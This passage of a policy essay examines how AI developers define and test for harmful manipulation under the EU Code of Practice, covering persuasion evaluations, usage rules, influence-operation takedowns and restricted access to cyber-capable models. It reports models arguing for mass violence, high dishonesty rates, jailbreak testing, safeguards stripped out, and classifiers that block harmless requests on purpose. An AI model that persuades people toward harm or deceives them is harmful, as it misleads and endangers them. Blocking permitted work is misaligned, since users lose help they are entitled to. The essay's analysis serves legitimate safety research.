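The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and can work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to comply with the Code, quotes the rest of the definition, which includes models that significantly enhance capabilities for persuasion, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

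Suppose a health ministry used a chatbot to give millions of people accurate reasons to vaccinate. The chatbot would target a large population through persuasion, over several turns, and a better model would significantly enhance its ability to persuade. The ministry falls outside the Code's definition only because the definition requires "distortion". Most people would agree that honest reasons don't distort anyone's beliefs, but the Code gives no test for distortion that a company could run.

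The reference to influence that people can't detect is more promising, because researchers can measure whether participants noticed that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. It would exclude the debunking experiments, where participants knew they were talking to an AI that challenged their beliefs. However, the word "particularly" makes hidden influence an example of the risk rather than a requirement. An openly partisan chatbot that told lies should still count, and presumably would.

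The definition is also broader than Article 5 because it mentions harm to democratic processes, whereas the ban requires significant harm to a person or group. A campaign that frightened voters with true but unrepresentative stories could be a systemic risk under the Code, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that a changed vote had significantly harmed the voter.

### The tier that METR left blank

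METR reads the Code as requiring companies to define their tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that their models have not yet reached. A company may use a standard of acceptable risk other than tiers for risks it identifies on its own initiative, but not for harmful manipulation or the other three compulsory risks. A company that judges a risk unacceptable must take corrective action before going ahead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

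METR's November 2025 template shows how difficult this is for manipulation. The template has two tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the first if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and the second if the challenges would take 40 hours. METR also wrote a tier for chemical and biological weapons, based on helping non-experts to cause more than 100 deaths, and two for loss of control. Under harmful manipulation, METR wrote that a company should define a measurable tier, but left the tier itself blank ("Risk tier: …").

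METR did list safeguards that the missing tier would trigger. A developer should avoid training or prompting its model to secretly influence users' opinions, and should publish the instructions it gives the model. The developer should also filter and monitor conversations, ban manipulative uses, and work with companies that build on the model. A social media platform, for instance, might restrict uses that would help one political group much more than others. The November version adds monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. These are mostly deployment controls, and several concern direction, but without a tier, nothing determines when a company must introduce them or how strong they must be.

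The August 2025 version of the template suggests a reason for the gap. It gives example threat scenarios, such as a destructive computer worm or a novice who develops a pathogen with a model's help, for cyberattacks, weapons, automated AI research and deceptive models, but not for manipulation. A company with no account of how manipulation would lead to disaster has little basis for choosing a level. The two studies that METR suggests as tests, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* and *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, are about persuasion. METR also warns that benchmark scores in general don't clearly correspond to a capacity for real-world harm.

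METR wrote the template to help companies fill in their own commitments and doesn't present it as a recommendation, so it would be unfair to treat the blank as evidence that nobody could write the tier. But the companies that had to fill it in have mostly done no better.

### How manipulation entered the frameworks

Google DeepMind and NVIDIA already covered manipulation or persuasion in December 2025. Four more of the twelve companies that METR compared have added it since:

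| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2025: not tracked | February 2026: a tracked capability |
| OpenAI | April 2025: persuasion removed | May 2026: a systemic risk, in a separate document |
| xAI | December 2025: malicious use and loss of control only | June 2026: one of four risk domains |
| Anthropic | December 2025: not among the risks it listed | July 2026: among the risks it listed |

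All four companies made the change before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and the Code is the most likely reason. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) credits the Code for the four domains in its footnotes. The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) attributes the update to the Code and to new laws in New York and California.

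California's law probably had little to do with it. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds, but only for catastrophic risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes the legal definition. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

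- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Persuasion isn't one of these routes, though it could be part of the second, because the definition of theft includes theft by false pretence. An AI agent that ran a fraud on its own might qualify if it took more than a billion dollars in a single incident. The single-incident requirement would be hard to meet, since fraudsters usually take smaller sums from many victims. Using a model to spread propaganda would not meet the definition, however many voters were misled, because a human would be directing the model and a stolen election is neither an injury nor a loss of property.

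The companies' documents fit this explanation. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with the Californian law and did not include manipulation. It added manipulation six months later, when it followed the Code's terminology.

### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic also published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. Its December 2025 announcement listed the risks covered by the framework as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, adds harmful manipulation to this list, which suggests that the company began covering it in the first half of 2026. The hub's summary describes a "tiered system" for testing models against these risks but doesn't give the wording of the tiers or the tests behind them.

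Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for persuasion. The company says the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in important fields such as AI development. It also studies election integrity, but outside those thresholds.

Anthropic kept the two documents separate because the compliance framework meets legal requirements, while the voluntary policy describes what the company believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. On manipulation, Anthropic has gone further to comply with the law than it did under its own view of best practice. OpenAI's position is similar, since its Preparedness Framework still leaves persuasion out. Neither company appears to have changed its mind about how dangerous persuasion is, and both might drop manipulation again if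 the law allowed it.

### Microsoft's empty levels

Microsoft defines harmful manipulation as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". Its framework is supposed to rate each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release, and Microsoft will pause development if it can't reduce the risk to medium.

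An appendix describes all four levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work. For manipulation, Microsoft writes only that it is researching how to test models before release and how to set criteria for acceptable risk. Nobody can tell when a model has reached the high level for manipulation, so Microsoft's promise to pause has no clear meaning there.

Microsoft's paragraph on loss of control is almost identical to its paragraph on manipulation, with only the name of the risk changed. The ability to escape human control isn't a skill that most users want for good ends, so the difficulty of separating harmful from helpful persuasion can't be the whole reason the levels are missing. Both risks are also new to the framework, and companies have less experience testing for them than for weapons or hacking.

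The medium level in the cyber section is the only level in Microsoft's framework that deals with influencing people. It covers models that help a low-skilled attacker with basic phishing or social engineering, and Microsoft can release such models under its ordinary rules.

A company with a good set of manipulation levels might still miss the models that reach them. Microsoft first screens its models with benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and examines only the strong performers more closely. None of these benchmarks measures persuasion, so Microsoft could easily miss a gain like the one Hackenburg and colleagues got by having a small model choose its most persuasive replies. Microsoft says it intends to replace the general benchmarks with more direct tests of each risk as evaluations improve.

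For now, Microsoft's main control is a ban on using its AI services to intentionally misinform people or manipulate their behaviour. Microsoft explains that the risks of persuasion often come from particular products and situations. This is a reasonable argument, and similar to OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring. But a usage ban applies equally to every model, so it gives Microsoft no reason to add safeguards as its models become more persuasive.

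### xAI's word game

xAI's June 2026 framework has separate subsections on how the company addresses weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but none on manipulation. xAI promises to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, but the framework contains no tier for manipulation. Its safeguards are general, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, and the only classifiers it lists under safety mitigations are for weapons.

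xAI had already tested for manipulation two months earlier. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the threat as models that are superhuman at manipulating people's beliefs, which someone could use for large-scale disinformation. The test was MakeMeSay, the game in which a model tries to trick another model into saying a codeword. Grok 4.20 had 15 turns to succeed against a version of Grok 3 Mini, a smaller xAI model. It won 8% of the games, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. Because the model did badly at such a simple game, xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk.

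A low MakeMeSay score is poor evidence that a model can't persuade people. The best evidence for this is Grok 4, which won only 13% of its MakeMeSay games. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, it raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20.9 points in one conversation. A model wins MakeMeSay by steering a conversation towards one word without the other player noticing, which has little to do with supplying plausible evidence for a false claim.

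The card also reports results more relevant to misuse, from automated audits in which xAI used system prompts to encourage various kinds of it. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and someone building a manipulative chatbot would probably put their instructions there. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of the audits, up from 16% for Grok 4, which xAI describes as a side effect of better obedience to such prompts. A threshold based only on the manipulation game would miss this increase and register an improvement, because Grok 4.20 did worse at the game than Grok 4.

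### Amazon, Mistral and Meta

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" for abilities that could significantly harm the public. When Amazon applied the framework to its Nova 2.0 Lite model, the thresholds covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Although Amazon had signed the Code, it had no manipulation tier for this model, and therefore no tests or safeguards tied to one.

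Mistral was not among the twelve companies whose published policies METR compared in December 2025, but that doesn't prove it had ignored the Code. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Mistral may therefore have written a manipulation tier that only regulators can read. That would satisfy the law, but voters and researchers couldn't judge whether the tier made sense.

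Meta was among the twelve, and its framework at the time had no category for persuasion or manipulation. Because Meta refused to sign, the Code's list of compulsory risks doesn't bind it. The AI Act still does, so the company has to show in some other way that it deals adequately with systemic risks.

Of these companies, only Google DeepMind has published both a level for manipulation and tests on people to go with it. It introduced the level two months after the Code came out, so the Code may have contributed to that too. So far, the legal duty has mostly led the other companies only to list manipulation as a risk. Listing it has some value, since a company that names a risk has to assess it and can't easily claim later that it never considered it. But listing it doesn't establish when a model has become too manipulative to release without further safeguards.

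### What a measurable tier might look like

Vague tiers are a problem for other risks too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that one framework did not clearly map its levels to particular tests or numerical thresholds. A measurable tier is harder to write for manipulation than for most risks, but a company could do it with existing methods.

METR's first cyber tier, which names a task, a success rate and a human standard, could serve as a template. A model might reach the equivalent tier for manipulation if, when told to argue for a false claim, it raises undecided adults' belief in that claim by at least 20 points (an illustrative number) in one conversation. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 would have reached this tier. Gemini 3 Pro and standard GPT-4o would have fallen short, and GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against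 the theories, would have been far below it.

This tier counts only movement towards false beliefs, so it seems to separate harmful from helpful persuasion. But the tested models had their normal safeguards on, so the results reflect both their skill and their willingness to use it. Under the Code, companies should define tiers by capability, and the obvious way to measure that is to remove the safeguards. When researchers did so with GPT-4o, it was about equally good at promoting conspiracy theories and debunking them. A tier based on skill alone would therefore mostly measure general persuasiveness again, even if every claim in the test were false.

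The Code lets companies address this problem by including a model's propensities in a tier. A company could set one limit on how far the model can move people towards false beliefs without safeguards, and a lower limit on how far it does so with them. Testing without safeguards would show how much damage a thief could do with a stolen copy, while testing with them would show how much help an ordinary user could get with misleading people. A model like GPT-5.2 might exceed the first limit but stay well below the second, and the company would then know that protecting the model from theft is more urgent than restricting its users.

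Choosing the numbers would still be difficult. METR's biological tier refers to more than 100 deaths, but nobody knows how many points beliefs must shift to swing an election or start a riot, so a company that set its threshold at 20 points could not show that 15 was safe. One conversation with a volunteer is also weak evidence of what a campaign aimed at a whole population would do, and the Code's definition describes such a campaign.

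Even an imperfect number would let outsiders check whether a company had kept to it. In 2025, xAI set a limit on dishonesty, which it treated as a loss-of-control risk. Under the limit, a model's dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on *MASK*, a test that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. A week after publishing the rule, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, as the essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out. xAI's defence was that few people would use the model as a general assistant. The company kept the limit in its December 2025 framework but dropped it from the June 2026 version, which added manipulation.

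## Refusals, usage rules and monitoring as controls on persuasion

A company without a manipulation threshold can still limit what people do with a persuasive model. It can train the model to refuse some requests, ban certain uses, and look for accounts that break the ban. OpenAI chose this approach in April 2025, when it stopped testing for persuasion before release, as Goldman and Kahn reported.

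These controls leave the skill in the model, so they work only if the company can tell a harmful request from an honest one. That is easy when the request states a harmful aim. A request for a message recruiting people to a terrorist group is reason enough to refuse, whoever sends it.

Political requests are much harder to judge. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments about data centres raising Americans' electricity bills. The operators posted the comments on X with links to real news stories. An American worried about her own bill could have written the same words. The campaign was deceptive because the operators were posing as Americans, which nobody could tell from the text of a comment.

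### Testing whether a model will try

Most persuasion tests measure whether a model succeeds, but the research organisation FAR.AI built the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval to measure whether a model is willing to try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which counts as an attempt any content apparently meant to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. The test ignores success partly because researchers can't ethically find out whether a model could talk real people into mass murder, and partly because an argument that fails with one listener may work on someone more vulnerable.

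The researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who initially rates the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the two talk for three rounds. GPT-4o also judges whether each of the persuader's messages tries to persuade, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini identifies refusals. The 600 statements fall into six groups of 100: harmless facts, harmless opinions (such as that cake is better than pie), controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone agrees are harmful. The last group covers violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture and the sexual assault of minors.

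The AI judge agreed with the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time, and 77% of the time on the most harmful topics. When the researchers used other models as judge and listener, GPT-4o's attempt rate on those topics ranged from 56% to 74%. The test is therefore too rough to rank similar models, but it can separate a model that nearly always complies from one that rarely does. The researchers also tried having the judge grade, on a 100-point scale, how strongly a model was trying to persuade, but it did this very poorly, so they kept a yes-or-no rating.

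Every model in the 2025 study argued for the harmless statements. On the most harmful topics, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost everything, Claude Opus 4 tried to persuade about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o tried in most cases. The researchers also asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same harmful acts. It refused all 100 requests, but it had tried to persuade someone else to commit the acts in 59 of 100 cases. OpenAI had apparently trained the model to recognise users who wanted to commit terrible acts themselves, but not users who wanted other people to commit them.

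### The 2026 rerun

FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models in February 2026. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found a large improvement at two companies and a reversal at the third:

| Model | Attempts on the most harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
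| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. FAR.AI's headline finding, that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, comes from the low setting. At the high setting, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

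The result doesn't depend on an elaborate prompt, since Gemini 3 Pro still made an attempt 75% of the time when the researchers gave it a shorter, plainer instruction. The attempt rate had risen and fallen across successive versions of Gemini Pro over the previous year with no trend, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro. This variation looks more like a side effect of other training changes than something Google was deliberately controlling.

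Google DeepMind's outside testers had earlier found that Gemini 3 Pro rarely gave overtly harmful answers. Both results could be right if the testers mostly asked for harmful content directly, because GPT-4o had also looked safe when asked directly.

Kowal and colleagues also disagree with Google DeepMind's conclusion that its trial gave no sign that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average odds of changing a belief had roughly doubled, and Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the newer model was more persuasive but the trial was too small to prove it. That is a reasonable best guess, although the error bars are wide enough that there may have been no change.

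More recently, Anthropic tested its own models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Without the legitimate requests, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Opus 4.7 handled all 600 appropriately, and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the scores fell to 94% and 90% respectively. They may have fallen because each step looks more innocent than the whole plan.

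### What a limit on willingness would add

A company could turn this kind of test into a threshold by promising, for example, not to release a model that attempts persuasion on more than 1% of FAR.AI's most harmful topics.

In the earlier invented example, a control let through a share *k* of good users and a share *l* of bad ones. With the control in place,

net effect = *g* × (*k* × *G* × *b* − *l* × *B* × *h*).

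A persuasion trial measures only *g*, the gain in the chance of success. A willingness test estimates *l*, at least for users who state their aim openly, and it can also estimate *k* if it includes legitimate requests. The shares *l* and *k* both affect whether the model does net good or net harm.

Models also seem to differ more in willingness than in skill. In the conspiracy experiments, the most persuasive model moved people towards a theory about twice as far as standard GPT-4o did. On FAR.AI's harmful topics, Gemini 3 Pro at its low setting was at least nine times as willing as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that a company worried about extremist recruitment has more to gain from measuring refusals than persuasive skill. Google DeepMind's threshold, which focuses on efficacy, did not capture Gemini's greater willingness.

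A limit on willingness would also be practical. The test takes about ten minutes to run on a company's hosted model and needs no human volunteers. Setting the limit doesn't require a forecast of how much harm would follow, because almost nobody has a good reason to persuade people to commit mass murder. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can get willingness close to zero.

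The same limit would be much harder to set for topics where people disagree about what is harmful. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI only 15–20% of the time. To raise that rate, a company would have to decide which theories were off limits. It probably shouldn't want its models to refuse at all on controversial issues, since a student preparing for a debate needs arguments for both sides.

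Measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests can't replace measuring its skill, because the harm from bad users depends on *g* × *l*. If a model keeps refusing 95% of harmful requests but becomes twice as persuasive, the 5% it answers do twice the damage. A test that records only whether the model refuses would show no change.

The limit also applies only while the safeguards are in place. When FAR.AI tested a copy of GPT-4o that it had retrained to remove them, attempts rose to between 93% and 100% on every kind of harmful topic. Anthropic found a similar gap when it tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign by themselves. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards, but without them Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. In practice, those two models would still have needed substantial human direction. A company that reported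 both results would give regulators much of what they need for the two limits suggested earlier, one with safeguards and one without.

### Three companies' rules on politics

Refusals work best on extreme requests, so companies rely more on their usage rules for ordinary politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban help with terrorism and deception, but they disagree about honest campaigning:

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
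|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a speech for a candidate to give | Allowed | Allowed | No rule against it |
| Honest campaign emails on a large scale | Banned | Allowed, if automated messages don't hide their origin | No rule against it |
| Fake accounts posing as ordinary voters | Banned | Banned | Banned as deception |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference, and manipulating or deceiving people. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines "campaigning" as producing or distributing messages on a large scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may get help with a speech or slogan that a person will deliver, but they may not use ChatGPT to write campaign emails, choose which voters should receive which message, or run a public campaign chatbot. The ban covers individually tailored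 messages even if a person checks each one. OpenAI confirmed in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it also refuses political advertisements.

This rule restricts scale whatever the message is, so nobody has to judge intent. The drawback is that it treats a volunteer making an honest case for a new school the same as a propagandist.

In 2024, Anthropic banned the use of its products to promote any candidate, party, issue or position. It narrowed the ban in August 2025 after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic said the new rule would cover deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters.

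ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November 2026. This version has no general ban on political advocacy and no longer lists voter targeting separately. It bans fake personas, hidden sponsorship, networks of supposedly independent news sites, and false claims about candidates or voting. These bans are closer to the philosophers' idea of manipulation as covert influence than a limit on scale is. But they depend on facts that a user can easily hide from the model, such as who is paying. The policy also names verification programmes through which vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can get adjusted safeguards, but it names none for political persuasion.

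Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the most permissive of the three. It bans making misleading claims about democratic processes and passing off AI-generated content as purely human work, when either is done "in order to deceive". Google can make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. It enforces the policy with automated systems and human reviewers, according to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* support page. The policy also forbids facilitating violent extremism, but Gemini 3 Pro still argued for it. Usage rules apply to customers, so the company also has to train the model to behave consistently with them.

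### What monitoring has caught

Companies look for breaches of these rules and publish some of what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. The main later reports with more evidence about the reach of such attempts are OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

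Both companies rate campaigns on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale. A Category One campaign stays within one community on one platform, while a Category Four campaign has reached mainstream media. The highest rating is Category Six.

| Campaign | Reported by | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments about data centres, from China | OpenAI | Little or no engagement | One |
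| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic | At least 8,913 articles, most with little engagement | Two |
| About 1,000 fake accounts for influencing Malaysian politics | Anthropic | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two |
| A fake think tank promoted from Russia | OpenAI | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Three (low end) |
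| "Fish Food", posts for the Russian Rybar network | OpenAI | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post | Three (top end) |
| "No Bell", articles about Africa by an apparently invented scholar | OpenAI | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page, and articles on African news sites | Four (low end) |
| Pro-Russian content for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Daily FM broadcasts | Four |

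Most of these campaigns reached few real people, and those that did better usually had an established outlet. In the Fish Food case, which comes close to a natural experiment, the operator generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six accounts posted one each. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

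This supports OpenAI's argument that testing the model before release would do little to predict the damage an influence operation can do. However, people can view a post without being persuaded by it, and none of the reports measures what readers came to believe. The operators also used the models mainly to write posts and articles, whereas the large effects in the experiments came from conversations. In one exception, Anthropic found that operators had cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. That operation would rank as minor on a scale based on audience size, although each of those contacts could have been in serious danger.

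The low numbers also result partly from how the companies collected them. A company can describe only the campaigns it finds, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to find. It may also have closed some accounts before they built an audience, in which case their small reach is evidence that monitoring works.

### Where these controls stop working

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. In other reports, the user described hundreds of staff and the use of Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, that the operators ran on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request or close an account.

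The campaign still attracted little attention. OpenAI found YouTube videos with at most four views and a meme with 108. According to the operators, social media platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. The platforms may therefore have done more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal did.

Single messages look innocent, so investigators have to search for patterns. OpenAI (2025) described its approach that October as a focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". One request for a comment about electricity prices is unremarkable, but repeated requests in Chinese for comments in the voices of different Americans are suspicious. Some patterns appear only after publication, as when the French network's sites published nearly identical articles about the Congo within three minutes of each other.

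AI companies also see only part of a campaign. Anthropic can often watch operators plan and write their material, which gives it a chance to act before a social media company could, but it cannot follow the campaign once the material goes live. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from outside investigators, and OpenAI began its No Bell investigation with a lead from Meta.

The usual reply is that late detection matters less for persuasion than for weapons, because the harm builds slowly. Google DeepMind uses this argument to justify moderate security for its models, and OpenAI says its campaigning limits are meant to give society "more time to adapt". The Russian think tank fits the argument. Its website dates from February 2025, and it still had a fairly small audience when OpenAI exposed it eighteen months later. In that many months, a company can close accounts, journalists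 can investigate, and readers can learn to distrust a source.

Monitoring can stop a campaign too late to protect an election. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic says all the disruptions in its report took place in December 2025 or later, so it acted at least two months after the vote.

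Fraud can be even faster. OpenAI banned a network, probably based in Cambodia, that used a chatbot and human operators to lure Indonesian men into a fake dating service and demand larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. Closing the accounts protects future victims but doesn't return the money already paid.

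## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two levels of access

Anthropic has a vetting programme for cybersecurity but not for political persuasion. On 9 June 2026, it released the same model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose safety classifiers block most security work. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and only a small group of vetted defenders could use it. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off both.

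### Why defenders need an attacker's skills

Attackers and defenders do many of the same tasks:

| Task | An attacker's purpose | A defender's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Studying an organisation's systems | Choosing a way in | Seeing what is exposed |
| Writing specialised software | Making malware | Making tools that detect malware |
| Looking for unknown flaws | Breaking in | Writing a patch |
| Running a trial attack | Rehearsing a real one | Finding weak points before a criminal does |

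Even obviously dangerous output can have legitimate uses. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic found that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit, or working attack code, for a known flaw in the core of Windows. A criminal could use that exploit against any computer that hasn't been patched, but a security team could also use it to show that the patch is urgent.

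The case for giving defenders a model first is stronger for hacking than for persuasion. A patched flaw is useless to attackers, so defenders who search early leave fewer flaws for them to find. Persuasion has no real equivalent, because a person who resists one campaign can still fall for the next.

Differential access means giving defenders advanced cyber abilities earlier than everyone else, or with fewer limits. The main argument for it is that refusing everyone won't keep the skill from attackers for long. Attackers can use downloadable models that are slightly behind the best, steal a leading model, or work for a government that builds its own. If defenders have to wait, attackers may get the skill before existing flaws are fixed. Training the skill out of the model would leave defenders in the same position.

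Under this approach, the more capable a model is, the more selective the developer should be about who can use it. A developer might release a weak hacking model to everybody, offer a stronger one in tiers, and give the most dangerous only to a few closely monitored defenders. Companies whose software many others rely on should get access first, because one patch from them can protect all their customers.

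The approach also has drawbacks. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are frequent targets, but many lack the money or staff to use an advanced model, so early access can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Anyone with access becomes a target for thieves. Someone also has to choose which defenders get access. Anthropic and OpenAI both run selective programmes, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power in the security industry, where access to models is now a competitive advantage.

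### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with nearly the most restrictive form of access. In April 2026, it offered Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, only to partners in the Project Glasswing programme. When Anthropic looked back on this decision in June, it gave no numerical threshold and wrote only that Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The thresholds in its voluntary safety policy don't cover cyberattacks.

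Glasswing started with 12 American technology and financial firms and soon added about 40 US software companies (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). In early June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack on that organisation alone could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). This fits the idea of starting with defenders whose work protects many others.

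By then, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). By October, the programme's total had passed 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026).

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", because verifying and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Counting discoveries therefore overstates the value of a head start for defenders. A long list of unpatched flaws could even add to the danger if stolen.

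### The June release

Fable 5 was Anthropic's attempt to give everyone a Mythos-class model without its hacking skills. Its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable 5 by training another model on its answers. When they detect either, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people who use Fable to write reports or plan holidays, so security researchers and biologists must have run into the safeguards far more often.

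Anthropic tested the safeguards in several ways before the launch. When testers ran a set of hacking tasks without trying to evade the classifiers, Fable made no progress on any of them. Fable also complied with none of the harmful requests that one outside partner sent, either plain or combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards).

Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic wrote that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. For that reason, it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic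 from business customers.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable handed over most requests in biology and chemistry. The company was worried about well-resourced attackers and about models' growing ability to do real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. Gene therapies use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A threshold that names a weapon therefore makes helpful and harmful skills in biology look much easier to separate than they are at this level.

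Anthropic planned a separate access programme for biomedical researchers, who would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still on. It lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners. Splitting access by subject lets a gene therapy laboratory do its work without also getting the model's hacking abilities.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

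A classifier can't always tell what a request is for, so Anthropic has it block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for flaws. The margin extends the block to requests with only a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

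A wider margin blocks more honest users, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 attackers and 99,900 honest users each send one request about cybersecurity. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90% of the attackers and 2% of the honest users. With a wide margin, it blocks 99% of the attackers and 20% of the honest users.

| Setting | Attackers stopped | Honest users blocked | Honest users blocked per attacker stopped |
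|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 90 | 1,998 | About 22 |
| Wide margin | 99 | 19,980 | About 202 |

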